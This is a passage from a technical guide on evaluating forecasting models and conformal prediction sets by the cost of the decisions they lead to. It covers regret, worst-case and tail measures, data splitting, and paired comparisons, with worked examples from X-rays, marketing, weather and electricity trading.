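2. Choose the action with the lowest value of t × Q + (1 − t) × M, where M is the most that the action could ever cost.
3. Put into the set every outcome for which that action costs at most Q.

The level t can vary from case to case, so the method can provide more coverage where it adds little cost. A single number determines how much extra cost is acceptable for extra coverage, and the method raises this number until the sets reach 1 − α coverage on the calibration data. This step preserves the usual average coverage guarantee even if the model's probabilities are wrong.

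Wang and Dobriban tested the method on a public database of chest X-rays with the four conditions in the table. They trained a classifier on 70% of the images, calibrated on 10% and tested on 20%, averaging the results over 20 random splits. They compared their method with the expected-cost rule applied to calibrated probabilities and with the method of Kiyani and colleagues, which pairs the in-set rule with sets designed for it. They also tried both set-based rules on three kinds of standard conformal sets. Besides average cost, they measured critical mistakes, in which a patient gets the action with the highest cost for their illness.

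With the first cost table, the new method had a slightly higher average cost than Kiyani and colleagues' method but made fewer critical mistakes. The expected-cost rule had the lowest average cost but made many more critical mistakes. On the standard sets, the in-set and penalized rules gave almost identical results.

The methods performed differently under the second table, with its tenfold costs. The costs of Kiyani and colleagues' method rose sharply as α grew, while the new method's costs stayed stable. The new method made almost no critical mistakes, and its average cost was close to that of the expected-cost rule. On the standard sets, the penalized rule had lower costs than the in-set rule once α reached 5%.

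Much of this follows from the cost tables. When a set contains a single condition, a doctor using the in-set rule chooses the ideal response to that condition. Under the penalized rule, the doctor orders more tests instead, but only if α is large enough.

| The set contains only | Choice with the in-set rule | More tests if α exceeds (first table) | More tests if α exceeds (second table) |
|---|---|---|---|
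| Normal | No action | 60% | 6% |
| Pneumonia | Antibiotics | 60% | 4.5% |
| COVID-19 | Quarantine | 50% | 3% |

Hardly anyone would accept a miss rate of 50%, so with the first table the two rules agree on all of these sets. An evaluator can do this calculation before running any experiments to see whether the choice of rule will matter.

Wang and Dobriban's other test was a simplified driving problem. A pretrained detector checked road images for hazards in three directions (ahead, left and right), so there were eight possible outcomes. The new method matched or beat every alternative on average cost. On the standard sets, the penalty lowered costs once α reached 3%.

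The X-ray results are no reason to abandon the expected-cost rule when the aim is the lowest average cost and the probabilities are good. The argument for the penalized rule is that it prevented critical mistakes. Wang and Dobriban also report lower penalized worst-case costs, but this is weak evidence because their rule minimizes that cost for any given set.

### How often each label occurs given the set

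The two doctors in the example from Hullman and colleagues acted differently because neither knew how often each condition was the true one given the set. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) describes how to measure these frequencies for yes-or-no outcomes. After calibration, the evaluator freezes the thresholds, takes a fresh labeled sample, and counts the true labels for each kind of set. There are at most four kinds: only "yes", only "no", both, or neither. The sample has to be fresh because the calibration cases helped set the thresholds.

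Zwart applied this to Tox21, a collection of laboratory tests that classify chemical compounds as active or inactive in ways linked to toxicity. In one of the tests, only 4.3% of 7,265 compounds are active. Zwart set the thresholds to cover at least 90% of each class with 90% confidence. On the fresh sample the sets covered 94% of compounds, and Zwart's counts give these frequencies:

| Prediction set | Share of compounds | Share of those that are active |
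|---|---|---|
| Only "inactive" | 7.4% | 1% |
| Both labels | 83.8% | 2% |
| Only "active" | 8.8% | 32% |

A set containing only "active" is wrong 68% of the time, even though coverage is 94%. Active compounds are so rare that even a modest error rate among the inactive ones produces more false positives than true positives.

The right response depends on these frequencies and on the costs. If a drug company must either discard or keep a compound marked only "active", it should discard it when keeping an active compound costs more than about 2.1 times as much as discarding a harmless one. Testing the compound is cheaper than discarding it if a conclusive test costs less than 68% as much as discarding a harmless one. Of the compounds whose set contains both labels, 2.4% are active, so testing them all is cheaper than keeping them all only if keeping an active compound costs more than about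 42 times as much as a test.

Zwart points out that two calibrations with the same coverage can have different label frequencies and so justify different actions. A single rule applied to all models can therefore lead to different actions for the same prediction set. If the rule is to minimize expected cost given the set, the evaluator estimates the label frequencies separately for each model. The set "active" may then justify discarding a compound when it comes from one model and testing it when it comes from another.

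### When the action changes the outcome

A doctor's choice of treatment does not change whether the patient had pneumonia when the X-ray was taken, but a shop's choice to send an advertising email can change whether the customer visits its website. In the shop's case, past data show only what followed the action it took.

Zheng and Jin's *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* builds one prediction set per action. The shop finds the worst result in each set, then picks the action whose worst result is best. Requiring coverage for the chosen action is circular because the choice depends on the sets, so Zheng and Jin first learn which action the rule will choose for each customer and hold that choice fixed. They then calibrate the sets on past customers who happened to receive the chosen action, weighting each customer by one divided by the probability of receiving that action.

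Zheng and Jin tried this on data from a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, two-thirds of whom were randomly chosen to receive an email. A customer who received one therefore has a weight of 1.5, and a customer who did not has a weight of 3. They used utilities, where higher is better.

| | Customer does not visit | Customer visits |
|---|---|---|
| No email | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Email | 0.10 | 0.90 |

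For comparison, they used the method of Kiyani and colleagues, which builds one set per customer regardless of the action. They varied α from 2% to 20%. At every α, the separate sets had coverage close to the target and higher guaranteed utility, while the single sets had coverage above the target. At low α, the gain came from customers who got no email. The separate sets more often ruled out a visit, which raised the guaranteed utility from 0.25 to 0.40. At higher α, the separate sets led the shop to email more customers.

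In a simulation with three actions and four outcomes, ignoring the effect of the action made coverage fall slightly below the target.

For utility, Zheng and Jin report the worst value in the chosen action's set, averaged over customers, rather than the utility the shop would receive. Because the emails went out at random, an evaluator could also estimate the shop's utility by applying the same weights to the recorded visits.

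### When a person makes the decision

In many uses, a person looks at the prediction set and makes the final choice by a rule that nobody can write down exactly. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme decision-makers. The first is an expert who recognizes the true label whenever the set contains it, so the expert's accuracy on each class equals the coverage of that class. The second guesses a label at random from the set, so accuracy also depends on set size. If every set had five labels and coverage were 90%, the expert would be right 90% of the time and the guesser 18%.

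Experiments can show what real people do. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered randomized trial. Some participants saw conformal sets, which grow when the model is less certain, and others saw sets of a fixed size. Participants given conformal sets were more accurate by a statistically significant margin. Both kinds of set had the same coverage guarantee, so coverage could not have predicted this result.

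*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas et al., 2024) compared conformal sets with two simpler displays, the model's top guess and a fixed number of top guesses. Each participant labeled 16 images from a pool of 80, some of which the researchers had corrupted so that they differed from the model's usual data. On easy images, participants shown prediction sets did no better than those shown the simpler displays, and sometimes did worse. The sets, especially small ones, appeared to help with the corrupted images. An evaluator who tested only easy images would conclude that the sets were not worth showing.

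Even if the sets help on average, they may help some groups more than others. A common proposal for fairness is to give every group the same coverage by calibrating each group separately. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether this leads to equal benefits. They recruited 600 people online, 200 for each of three tasks:

- naming a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, with 20 options and four age groups, one of them "unknown"
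- naming a person's occupation from a short biography, with 10 options and two gender groups
- naming the emotion in a voice recording, with 8 options and two gender groups

Within each task, the researchers randomly assigned 50 people to each of four conditions. People in one condition had no help. Those in the others saw ordinary conformal sets, sets calibrated separately by group, or sets from a non-conformal method that fixes the average size. All three methods had a 90% coverage target. After 20 practice rounds, each person answered 50 questions, for 30,000 answers across all tasks.

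The researchers measured each group's benefit by how much the sets raised the odds of a correct answer, compared with no help. In the photograph task, for example, ordinary sets multiplied the odds by 1.34 for pictures of younger people but by only 1.06 for pictures of people of unknown age. The ratio is 1.26, where 1 would mean equal benefit.

| Task | Ratio, ordinary sets | Ratio, equal coverage | Gap in average set size, ordinary sets | Gap in average set size, equal coverage |
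|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.75 | 3.16 |
| Biographies | 1.12 | 1.33 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Voices | 1.01 | 1.28 | 0.07 | 0.71 |

Equalizing coverage made the benefits less equal in all three tasks. Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to set size. To raise coverage for a group that is harder for the model to predict, the method has to add labels to that group's sets, which makes them less helpful. It can also shorten the sets of the easier group, which was already doing well. In the photograph task, the sets with equal coverage lowered the estimated odds of a correct answer for pictures of older people by 9%, though the result was not statistically significant.

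Several other results for single groups were also not significant at the 5% level, mostly in the photograph task, where each group had fewer pictures. The ratio compares the group that benefited most with the one that benefited least, so it cannot be below 1, and chance alone tends to push it above 1. The ratio's rise in all three tasks is more convincing evidence.

Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing set size, or the share of sets with a single label, instead of coverage. The trials do not test this directly, and one result counts against relying on average size. In the biography task, the non-conformal method gave women and men sets whose average sizes differed by only 0.01 labels, yet its ratio was 1.34, about as high as with equal coverage.

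All of these trials measured accuracy, which counts every mistake equally. To measure decision cost, an evaluator could use the same design, assigning people at random to different models, and apply the cost table to the actions they choose. Sending a sick patient home would then count as a worse mistake than ordering an unnecessary test.

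## Choosing between average cost, regret and worst-case cost

Once an evaluator has fixed the costs and the decision rule, each test case gives one decision cost per model. The evaluator must summarize hundreds of these costs in one or two numbers, and the choice of summary can change which model ranks first. Average cost and average regret always rank models the same way on the same test cases, but worst-case cost and measures of the worst days can rank them differently.

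### Average cost and average regret give the same ranking

For m test cases, write zᵢ for the action a model leads to in case i and yᵢ for the true outcome. Then

average regret = (1/m) × Σ [c(zᵢ, yᵢ) − c(z\*(yᵢ), yᵢ)] = average cost − average hindsight cost.

A model's average regret is its average cost minus the average hindsight cost, which depends on the outcomes and the available actions but is the same for every model. In the two-plan example, the average hindsight cost is 9.95, and the firm pays 10 on average with set B and 12 with set A. Its average regret is therefore 0.05 with set B and 2.05 with set A, so the sets differ by 2 on either measure.

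Cost and regret can lead to different conclusions when the test cases differ. Mukherjee and Panda (2026), in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, tested price forecasts for a battery that buys and sells electricity on India's day-ahead market. They measured profit, so regret is the profit with perfect foresight minus the profit earned. Over 1,158 days, a simple average of three statistical forecasts earned 6,427 thousand rupees per megawatt per year, with a regret of 243 thousand. Over 53 later days, the same method earned at a yearly rate of 8,400 thousand, but its regret rose to 290 thousand. Profit rose because the market had become more profitable, even though the forecasts fell slightly further short of the perfect-foresight profit.

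### How much a better model could still gain

Regret is the most a better model could save the firm, which can't be worked out from average cost alone. If the average cost is 10 and the regret is 0.05, even perfect foresight would save only 0.05.

No forecaster has perfect foresight, though, so some regret is unavoidable. Mukherjee and Panda split expected regret into two parts that are never negative:

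- the cost of the best decision possible with the information available, minus the hindsight cost
- the cost of the actual decision, minus the cost of that best possible decision.

A better method can reduce only the second part. The firm gets the same forecast every time, so the best it can do is always choose plan 1, at an average cost of 10. All of set B's regret is therefore unavoidable, while 2.00 of set A's 2.05 is avoidable. With real data nobody knows the true probabilities, so evaluators usually can't separate the two parts, but the regret of a simple baseline gives some idea of what is achievable.

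The same gain can look large or small depending on what it is a percentage of. In the battery test, the average of three forecasts earned 47 thousand rupees more than the best decision-focused model (one trained to improve the decision as well as the forecast). That gain is 16% of that model's regret but 0.7% of the profit with perfect foresight.

Dividing regret by hindsight cost is especially misleading when the hindsight cost is close to zero. Suppose the hindsight cost is $1 on Monday and $100 on Tuesday. Model P has a regret of $1 on Monday and none on Tuesday, while Model Q has none on Monday and $20 on Tuesday. The average of the daily percentages is 50% for P and 10% for Q, although Q's total regret is 20 times as large. Dividing total regret by total hindsight cost gives about 1% for P and 20% for Q, which correctly ranks P as better. This method also fails if the total hindsight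 cost is near zero or negative, as it can be when some days bring a profit and others a loss.

Raeth and Ludwig (2025) encountered a similar problem in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* when they compared Arches, a machine-learning weather model, with the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts. For each decision, they measured the gap between the cost the forecast implied and the cost that resulted. At wind farms where the physics-based model's gap was small, a slightly larger gap for Arches looked like a big percentage loss. A map of percentages by wind farm could therefore favor the physics-based model even when the combined figures favored Arches.

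### A set that is too small can lower worst-case cost

Unlike average cost and regret, worst-case cost does not depend on the actual outcome, so a model can lower it just by producing prediction sets that are too small.

Suppose the canteen's forecast is 100 lunches, and each of the ten calibration errors is equally likely to fall above or below it. The table shows the results when the manager makes the robust decision with smaller and smaller sets.

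| Prediction set | Lunches cooked | Worst-case cost | Coverage | Days that cost more than the worst case | Average cost | Highest actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 to 115 | 105 | $270 | 90% | 10% | $244 | $306 |
| 95 to 105 | 102 | $225 | 40% | 60% | $240 | $318 |
| 100 only | 100 | $200 | 0% | 100% | $239 | $326 |

The calculated worst case falls by $70 from the top row to the bottom, while the highest actual cost rises by $20 and the average cost changes by only about $5. Ranking by calculated worst case would put the last set far ahead, even though the actual cost exceeds that set's calculated worst case every day.

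Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves that the limit holds at least as often as the set contains the truth. With 40% coverage, this guarantees only that the limit holds at least 40% of the time.

The actual cost can also stay within the limit more often than the set contains the true costs. Set B misses the true costs of the two plans in 10% of cases, but plan 1 costs more than its limit of 11.5 in only 5%. An evaluator should therefore report both coverage and how often the actual cost exceeds the limit. A limit that is almost never exceeded may just be loose, as Zhao and colleagues warn about limits on regret.

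Small sets can still lead to good decisions. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) tested robust decisions on the problem of choosing among 50 items at the lowest cost. The best balance between average and worst results on new data came from sets so small that they contained no training points. However, the guarantee applied to none of the test cases.

Choosing a set size by coverage alone can lead to high regret. In *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, Zhou and Zhu (2026) varied the size of the sets in four simulated problems: a linear program, stock ordering, a portfolio and a shortest path. They compared three common ways of keeping the miss rate below 5%, and all three had high regret. Smaller sets usually missed more often but had lower regret. In the stock and portfolio problems, however, some sizes were no better than another size on either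 measure, so there was no reason to choose them.

Comparing worst-case costs is fairer when the models have the same measured coverage. Even then, the model with the lowest worst-case cost may not have the lowest regret, as happens in the building-energy data of Chen and colleagues.

The expected cost implied by a probability forecast can be too optimistic in the same way, so Raeth and Ludwig measured the cost gap. But a small gap doesn't show that the decision was good. Switching off a wind turbine has a known, fixed cost, so the gap is zero even if running the turbine would have been much more profitable. The gap for a single case also includes chance. If an action costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, even a perfect forecast gives an expected cost of 5, which is off by 5 every time.

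For this reason, actual costs are the more useful part of their results. In a simulated frost-protection task, the two weather models had similar standard forecast scores 15 days ahead. Acting on Arches forecasts cost up to 15% less than acting on the other model's for crops that tolerate colder temperatures, but up to 11% more for frost-sensitive crops.

### Regret on the worst days

Two models with the same average regret can differ greatly in their worst cases. Tail regret is the average regret over a share of cases with the highest regret, such as the worst 10%. It applies the conditional value at risk to regret instead of cost.

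Tail regret and tail cost can favor opposite choices. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two routes. Route A always takes 30 minutes. Route B usually takes 40 minutes, but takes 5 on the one day in ten when a fast tunnel is open.

| Minutes | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 30 | 36.5 |
| Average regret | 2.5 | 9 |
| Average time in the worst 10% of cases | 30 | 40 |
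| Average regret in the worst 10% of cases | 25 | 10 |

Route A is better on the first three measures. Route B is better on tail regret because Route A takes 25 minutes longer than the best choice whenever the tunnel is open. Most commuters would still prefer Route A. Tail regret makes more sense for someone who suffers from missed opportunities, such as a fund manager whose clients compare the fund with its best-performing rivals.

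Tail regret also depends on the alternatives. If the other road took 20 minutes on most days and 60 on one day in ten, Route A's tail regret would be 10 instead of 25, although its travel time would be the same.

Mandi and colleagues compared three ways of training a model: for accurate predictions, for low average regret, and for low tail regret. The table shows the average regret in the worst 10% of 1,000 test cases, averaged over five runs. In the "uneven risk" data, some options are good on average but occasionally very bad.

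| Problem | Trained for accuracy | Trained for average regret | Trained for tail regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, standard data | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Shortest path, uneven risk | 5.36 | 11.04 | 5.07 |
| Choosing items, standard data | 2.30 | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| Choosing items, uneven risk | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.07 |

When risk was uneven, training for low average regret roughly doubled tail regret compared with training for accuracy. But the researchers designed these data so that the best choice on average would differ from the best choice in the tail. On a scheduling problem with electricity prices, before they added extra risk, training for tail regret lowered tail regret by only about 1% compared with training for average regret.

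A tail average also uses few cases. The worst 10% of 1,000 cases is 100 cases, but the worst 10% of 50 days is only five days, so one unusual day can determine how the models rank.

### The share of attainable value

An evaluator can also report how much of the possible improvement a model achieved:

share of attainable value = (baseline cost − model's cost) / (baseline cost − hindsight cost).

A share of 0 means no improvement over the baseline, 1 means perfect decisions, and a negative share means the baseline was better. Weather researchers call this share relative economic value when the baseline user knows only how often an event normally happens. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) uses it to judge an AI weather model by how well its forecasts help people decide whether to prepare for extreme weather.

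On the same test cases, the share ranks models in the same order as average cost, provided that the hindsight cost is below the baseline cost. The size of the differences depends heavily on the baseline. The battery results of Mukherjee and Panda give these shares, where the first baseline earns nothing and the second forecasts that today's prices will be the same as yesterday's:

| Forecast | Regret (thousand rupees) | Share, compared with not trading | Share, compared with yesterday's prices |
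|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three forecasts | 243 | 96.4% | 41% |
| Best decision-focused model | 290 | 95.7% | 30% |
| Regression | 317 | 95.2% | 23% |
| Yesterday's prices | 414 | 93.8% | 0% |

When the baseline is not trading, even using yesterday's prices as the forecast captures almost 94% of the value, so all the forecasts look equally good. The harder baseline shows the differences more clearly. *From electricity prices to profits* (2026) also found that strategies using single-value price forecasts earned close to or above 90% of the perfect-foresight profit. Strategies using probability forecasts weren't clearly more profitable, but they substantially reduced risk, which average profit doesn't measure.

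### Missed events and false alarms

When the decision is whether to prepare for an event, the evaluator can count two kinds of mistakes. Suppose a town has 10 icy nights out of 100, and salting the roads costs $1,000 and prevents all damage. Model R misses one icy night and leads to salting on 15 nights without ice. Model S misses four icy nights but leads to only two false alarms. Total regret is

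regret = false alarms × cost of salting + misses × (damage − cost of salting).

| Damage on an unsalted icy night | Total cost, Model R | Total cost, Model S | Share of attainable value, R | Share of attainable value, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $34,000 | $48,000 | 73% | 58% |
| $4,000 | $28,000 | $24,000 | 40% | 53% |
| $2,000 | $26,000 | $16,000 | −60% | 40% |

Model R is better when an icy road causes a lot of damage, and Model S when it causes less. At $2,000, the town would do better never to salt than to follow Model R. The two error counts are the same in every row, so choosing between the models also requires knowing the costs. The evaluator also needs to define the false-alarm rate, because Model R's 15 false alarms are 17% of the nights without ice but 63% of the nights on which the town salts.

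The range of users who benefit from a forecast can matter as much as its highest value to any one user. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single forecast of unusually warm weather one day ahead was useful only to people whose cost of preparing was between 6% and 56% of the loss that preparing would prevent. An ensemble, a collection of possible forecasts, was useful when the cost was between 1% and 71% of that loss.

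Such figures often assume that the user picks the best possible warning threshold. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) reports the highest value that any tested threshold achieved at each ratio of cost to loss, and notes that a threshold fixed in advance may achieve less. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which forecasts extreme rain, also reports the maximum over thresholds.

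### One weather model, seven ways of making decisions

*Decision-Oriented Uncertainty Quantification for Risk Control in Earth System Spatiotemporal Foundation Models* (Lu, Duan and colleagues, September 2026) shows how much average cost, regret and worst-case cost can differ when the forecast stays the same. The study compared seven ways of turning a single model's forecasts into decisions for three tasks: warning of extreme rain, allocating resources in heatwaves, and setting energy reserves.

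The simplest method acts on a single forecast. Another draws sample forecasts and picks the action with the lowest average loss. Of two standard conformal methods, one calibrates the weather forecasts and the other calibrates a general decision loss. Lu and colleagues propose a method that first corrects each action's estimated loss. It then adds a margin from held-out data to get a limit that should exceed the actual loss 90% of the time, and picks the action with the lowest limit. They also tested it without the correction and without the margin.

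The seven methods differed in decision quality even though they all had the same typical forecast error, 0.842. The six that use a range of forecasts also had the same continuous ranked probability score, 0.486, which measures how close the whole forecast distribution is to the outcome.

| Method | Coverage | Regret | Missed events | False alarms | Loss stayed within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
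| Single forecast | – | 0.201 | 19.6% | 14.5% | – |
| Average over samples | 84.7% | 0.162 | 16.8% | 12.8% | 82.4% |
| Conformal forecast | 90.1% | 0.139 | 14.2% | 11.7% | 84.9% |
| Conformal risk control | 90.3% | 0.145 | 15.1% | 10.9% | 89.6% |
| New method, no correction | 90.2% | 0.129 | 11.7% | 11.5% | 89.8% |
| New method, no margin | 85.8% | 0.121 | 10.2% | 11.6% | 85.2% |
| New method | 90.4% | 0.113 | 9.1% | 11.2% | 90.2% |

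The version without the margin covered only 85.8% of outcomes, yet it had lower regret than three methods with about 90% coverage. Conformal risk control had the fewest false alarms, but it missed more events and had higher regret than the conformal forecast. The conformal forecast covered the weather at the target rate, but the loss stayed within its limit only 84.9% of the time, so a limit on loss needs to be checked separately from coverage.

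The new method reduced regret by 18.7% compared with the conformal forecast. The reduction ranged from 14.8% for energy reserves to 23.4% for rain warnings. In a separate test on more extreme weather, the new method's regret rose to 0.148, still below 0.192 for the conformal forecast and 0.188 for conformal risk control.

Lu and colleagues also report that utility rose by 11.6%, but this figure is harder to interpret. They treat utility as the negative of loss, so regret and utility should add up to the same total for every method on the same test cases. The totals are between 0.81 and 0.82 for the four standard methods, but between 0.87 and 0.88 for the three versions of the new method. Different units wouldn't explain this, because regret and utility both change by 0.023 between the sample average and the conformal forecast, whereas between the conformal forecast and the new method without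 the correction, regret falls by 0.010 and utility rises by 0.054. The regret and error rates are therefore better evidence than the utility figures.

A marine heatwave in the Pacific shows how using a limit on loss can change a decision. The average forecast was 1.6 degrees above normal, but the actual peak was 2.3 degrees. The estimated losses were 0.42 for no advisory, 0.18 for closer monitoring and 0.20 for a severe advisory, so monitoring had the lowest estimated loss. After calibration, the limits on loss were 0.59, 0.24 and 0.20, so the severe advisory had the lowest limit. The severe advisory was a sensible choice in this case, but a single event can't show whether the extra caution reduces losses on average.

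### What to report with each score

| Score | Question | How it can mislead | Report with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | What do the decisions cost? | It doesn't show how much anyone could still save | Average hindsight cost |
| Average regret | How much more do they cost than perfect decisions? | Part of it may be unavoidable | Average cost and a simple baseline's regret |
| Percentage regret | How large is regret compared with hindsight cost? | It can be huge when hindsight cost is near zero | Regret in money |
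| Worst-case cost | What is the highest cost within the prediction set? | Smaller sets lower it, even if they miss the truth | Coverage and how often actual cost exceeds it |
| Cost gap | Did the forecast imply the right cost? | A poor action with a fixed cost has no gap | Average cost |
| Tail regret | How much worse than perfect are the worst decisions? | It can favor choices that cost more on average | Average cost and the number of cases in the tail |
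| Share of attainable value | How much of the possible improvement did the model achieve? | An easy baseline makes all models look good | The baseline and the gain in money |
| Missed events and false alarms | Which mistakes occur, and how often? | Reducing one can increase the other | Both rates, the event's frequency and the cost of each mistake |

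## Running the comparison and checking that it can be trusted

A model can look cheaper because it is better, but also because someone tuned it on the test data or because a few expensive days happened to go its way. An evaluator can rule out many false wins by working in this order:

1. Divide the cases into four groups: one to fit the forecasting model, one to learn the shape of the prediction sets, one to set their final size, and one for testing.
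2. Turn every model's output into actions with the same decision rule, the same list of allowed actions and the same solver, which is the software that searches for the best action.
3. Put simple baselines through the same steps, including a point forecast.
4. For each test case, record every model's cost and whether its prediction set contained the truth.
5. Subtract one model's cost from the other's in each case, then compute the average difference and its uncertainty.

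### Separate data for each step

Chen and colleagues used all four groups to compare prediction sets on 768 building designs. They fitted the forecasting model on 320 designs, learned the shape of the sets on 160, set the final size on 144 and tested on the remaining 144. They repeated this with 80 random divisions of the data. Methods with a fixed shape don't need the second group to learn a shape, so most of them could use both middle groups to set their size, which gave them 304 designs instead of 144.

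Setting the size again on fresh data is called recalibration, and a small example shows why it is needed. A firm has forecasts for two costs and wants a limit on the error of one of them, with 80% coverage. The two errors are independent and follow the same distribution. With four calibration cases, each limit is the error at position 5 × 0.8 = 4 in the sorted list, which is the largest of the four. If the firm chooses one of the two limits in advance, that limit covers a new case 80% of the time.

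Now suppose the firm looks at both limits and keeps the smaller one. A limit can be small because the four calibration errors happened to be small, so the firm tends to pick the luckier sample. Given the calibration data, each limit's coverage exceeds x with probability 1 − x⁴. The average coverage of the smaller limit is therefore

∫₀¹ (1 − x⁴)² dx = 1 − 2/5 + 1/9 ≈ 0.71.

Choosing a forecast has lowered the firm's coverage from 80% to 71%. To recalibrate, the firm keeps the forecast it chose, collects four new cases and uses the largest of their errors as the limit. Because these errors played no part in the choice, the next error is again equally likely to take any of the five places in the ranking, and coverage returns to 80%.

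The drop in coverage grows with the number of options and shrinks with more data. With 99 calibration cases, choosing between two limits lowers coverage to about 78%, and choosing among ten lowers it to about 74%. Learning a shape means choosing among infinitely many options, but similar shapes give similar results, so the drop can still be small.

Recalibration made little difference to coverage in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. At a 90% target, their learned sets covered 89.4% of the building cases without recalibration and 90.0% with it. On three simulated problems, coverage without recalibration was slightly above 90%. Their method had only a few numbers to adjust, such as the rotation and proportions of a four-sided set, which left little room to overfit. However, in a simulation with four outcomes instead of two, coverage without recalibration fell below the target.

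Chen and colleagues also derived how the two middle groups affect the worst-case cost. The error from learning the shape shrinks more slowly with extra data than the error from setting the size, so they suggest using the larger share of cases to learn the shape. But if too few cases remain for recalibration, coverage becomes unstable.

Building intervals from the data used to fit the forecasting model causes a similar problem, because a model's errors are smaller on that data than on new data. *From electricity prices to profits* measured this effect on German and Spanish electricity prices, using intervals meant to cover 95% of prices. Intervals built from the fitting errors covered 92.6% of German prices and 93.3% of Spanish ones, while those built from errors on 182 separate days covered 94.5% and 94.9%.

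Holding data back for calibration can lower profit, though. When trading cost €40 per megawatt-hour, the forecasts with reused data earned 83.8% of the perfect-foresight profit in Germany, while those with separate data earned 80.1%, probably because the first model learned from 364 days and the second from only 182. A third method split the year at random many times, using each day sometimes for fitting and sometimes for calibration. It covered 95.4% of German prices and earned 84.3% of the perfect-foresight profit. An evaluator can use such methods to build a forecast, but the test period must stay outside all the splits, and with time series it should come last.

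### Equal treatment and simple baselines

The same study shows how much a comparison depends on what each model is allowed to do. A battery operator buys electricity in one hour and sells it in a later hour of the same day. The table shows what share of the perfect-foresight profit each of four strategies earned over three years, at a cost of €40 per megawatt-hour.

| Strategy | Germany | Spain |
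|---|---|---|
| Buy at 4 a.m. and sell at 8 p.m. every day | 14.7% | −150.2% |
| Point forecast, trades every day | 80.4% | 40.2% |
| Point forecast, may skip a day | 83.0% | 61.4% |
| Best probability forecast, may skip a day | 85.5% | 67.0% |

A fair point-forecast baseline needs the same options as the model under test. In Spain, the second and fourth rows differ by 27 percentage points, but about 21 of those points come from being allowed to skip a day, which is also possible with a point forecast, rather than from the probability forecast itself.

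Even the remaining 5.5 points may be an overestimate. The probability strategies skipped a day when the chance of a loss exceeded a threshold, and the reported threshold is the one that earned the most in the test period. A real operator would have had to choose it beforehand. The evaluator can do the same by choosing the threshold on earlier data and keeping it fixed during the test.

Solvers should be chosen with the same care. Chen and colleagues compared an exact method for learning the shape of their sets with a faster approximate one. The approximate method's worst-case cost was between 1.0% and 9.3% higher, depending on the amount of data. A gap that large could determine which of two models ranks higher if only one of them had the exact solver.

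Results should include coverage alongside cost, with an allowance for chance. With 144 cases to set the size and 144 to test it, the measured coverage of sets with a 90% target should have a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points across divisions of the data. Across Chen and colleagues' 80 divisions, it was 3.3 points. Two models with 88% and 92% coverage on a single division may therefore have equally reliable sets.

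### Paired differences and rare expensive cases

Costs are usually much noisier than coverage because a few cases can make up most of the total. The town in the earlier example salts its roads for $1,000 a night to prevent $10,000 of ice damage. Over 100 nights, salting and ice damage cost the town $34,000 with Model R (one miss, 15 false alarms) and $48,000 with Model S (four misses, two false alarms).

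Suppose that S also missed the night that R missed, and that both of S's false alarms were false alarms for R too. The two models then differ on only 16 nights:

| Number of nights | What happened | Cost with S minus cost with R |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ice, and only R led to salting | +$9,000 |
| 13 | No ice, and only R led to salting | −$1,000 |
| 84 | Same action | $0 |

Write dᵢ for the difference on night i, d̄ for the average difference and m for the number of nights. The uncertainty of d̄ is its standard error:

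s² = Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² / (m − 1)

standard error = s / √m.

Here d̄ is $140 and s is about $1,600, so the standard error is $160. An approximate 95% interval for the true difference is 140 ± 1.96 × 160, or from −$174 to $454 a night. Model R saved the town $14,000, but the interval includes zero, so the comparison does not establish that R is cheaper. If S had led to salting on two of those three icy nights, S would have cost less overall.

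Pairing the nights already reduces the standard error. If we treated the two lists of costs as unrelated samples, it would be $224, because the damage on the night that both models missed would count as a difference between the models.

Now suppose each model also gives a temperature interval. R's interval contains the truth on 90 nights and S's on 80, and S's misses whenever R's does. The average difference in coverage is 10 percentage points with a standard error of 3, so R's coverage is clearly higher. If the same pattern continued, about 35 nights would be enough to establish the coverage ranking, compared with about 500 for the cost ranking. The cost ranking needs more nights because three nights account for 95% of the sum of squared cost differences, whereas the coverage difference on a single night is at most 1.

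With so few decisive nights, the 1.96 rule is only approximate. A bootstrap is a useful check, which involves drawing 100 nights at random from the test data, allowing repeats, recomputing the difference, and doing this thousands of times. Model S has the lower cost in roughly one draw in five. Each draw must use the same nights for both models, or the benefit of pairing is lost.

Both calculations assume that nights are independent, but cold weather comes in spells. The evaluator can draw whole weeks instead of single nights, or use the Diebold–Mariano test, a standard test of paired forecast losses that can allow for correlation between neighboring days. Results from random divisions of one dataset are not independent either. The 80 divisions of Chen and colleagues give 11,520 test results from only 768 designs. Dividing the spread across divisions by √80 would treat them as 80 separate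 datasets and make the averages look more certain than they are.

### How battery trading can reward overstated uncertainty

More data and careful pairing can't help if the decision rule favors dishonest forecasts. Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies*, make this objection to the popular practice of ranking electricity price forecasts by the profit a simulated battery earns using each one. Researchers often use the following trading rule.

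1. Use the median forecast to find the cheapest hour, for buying, and the most expensive hour, for selling.
2. Place a buy order with a price limit at the forecast's 1 − α quantile for the cheap hour. With α = 0.2, this is a price that the forecast expects the market to stay below 80% of the time.
3. Place a sell order with a limit at the α quantile for the expensive hour, a price that the forecast expects the market to stay above 80% of the time.
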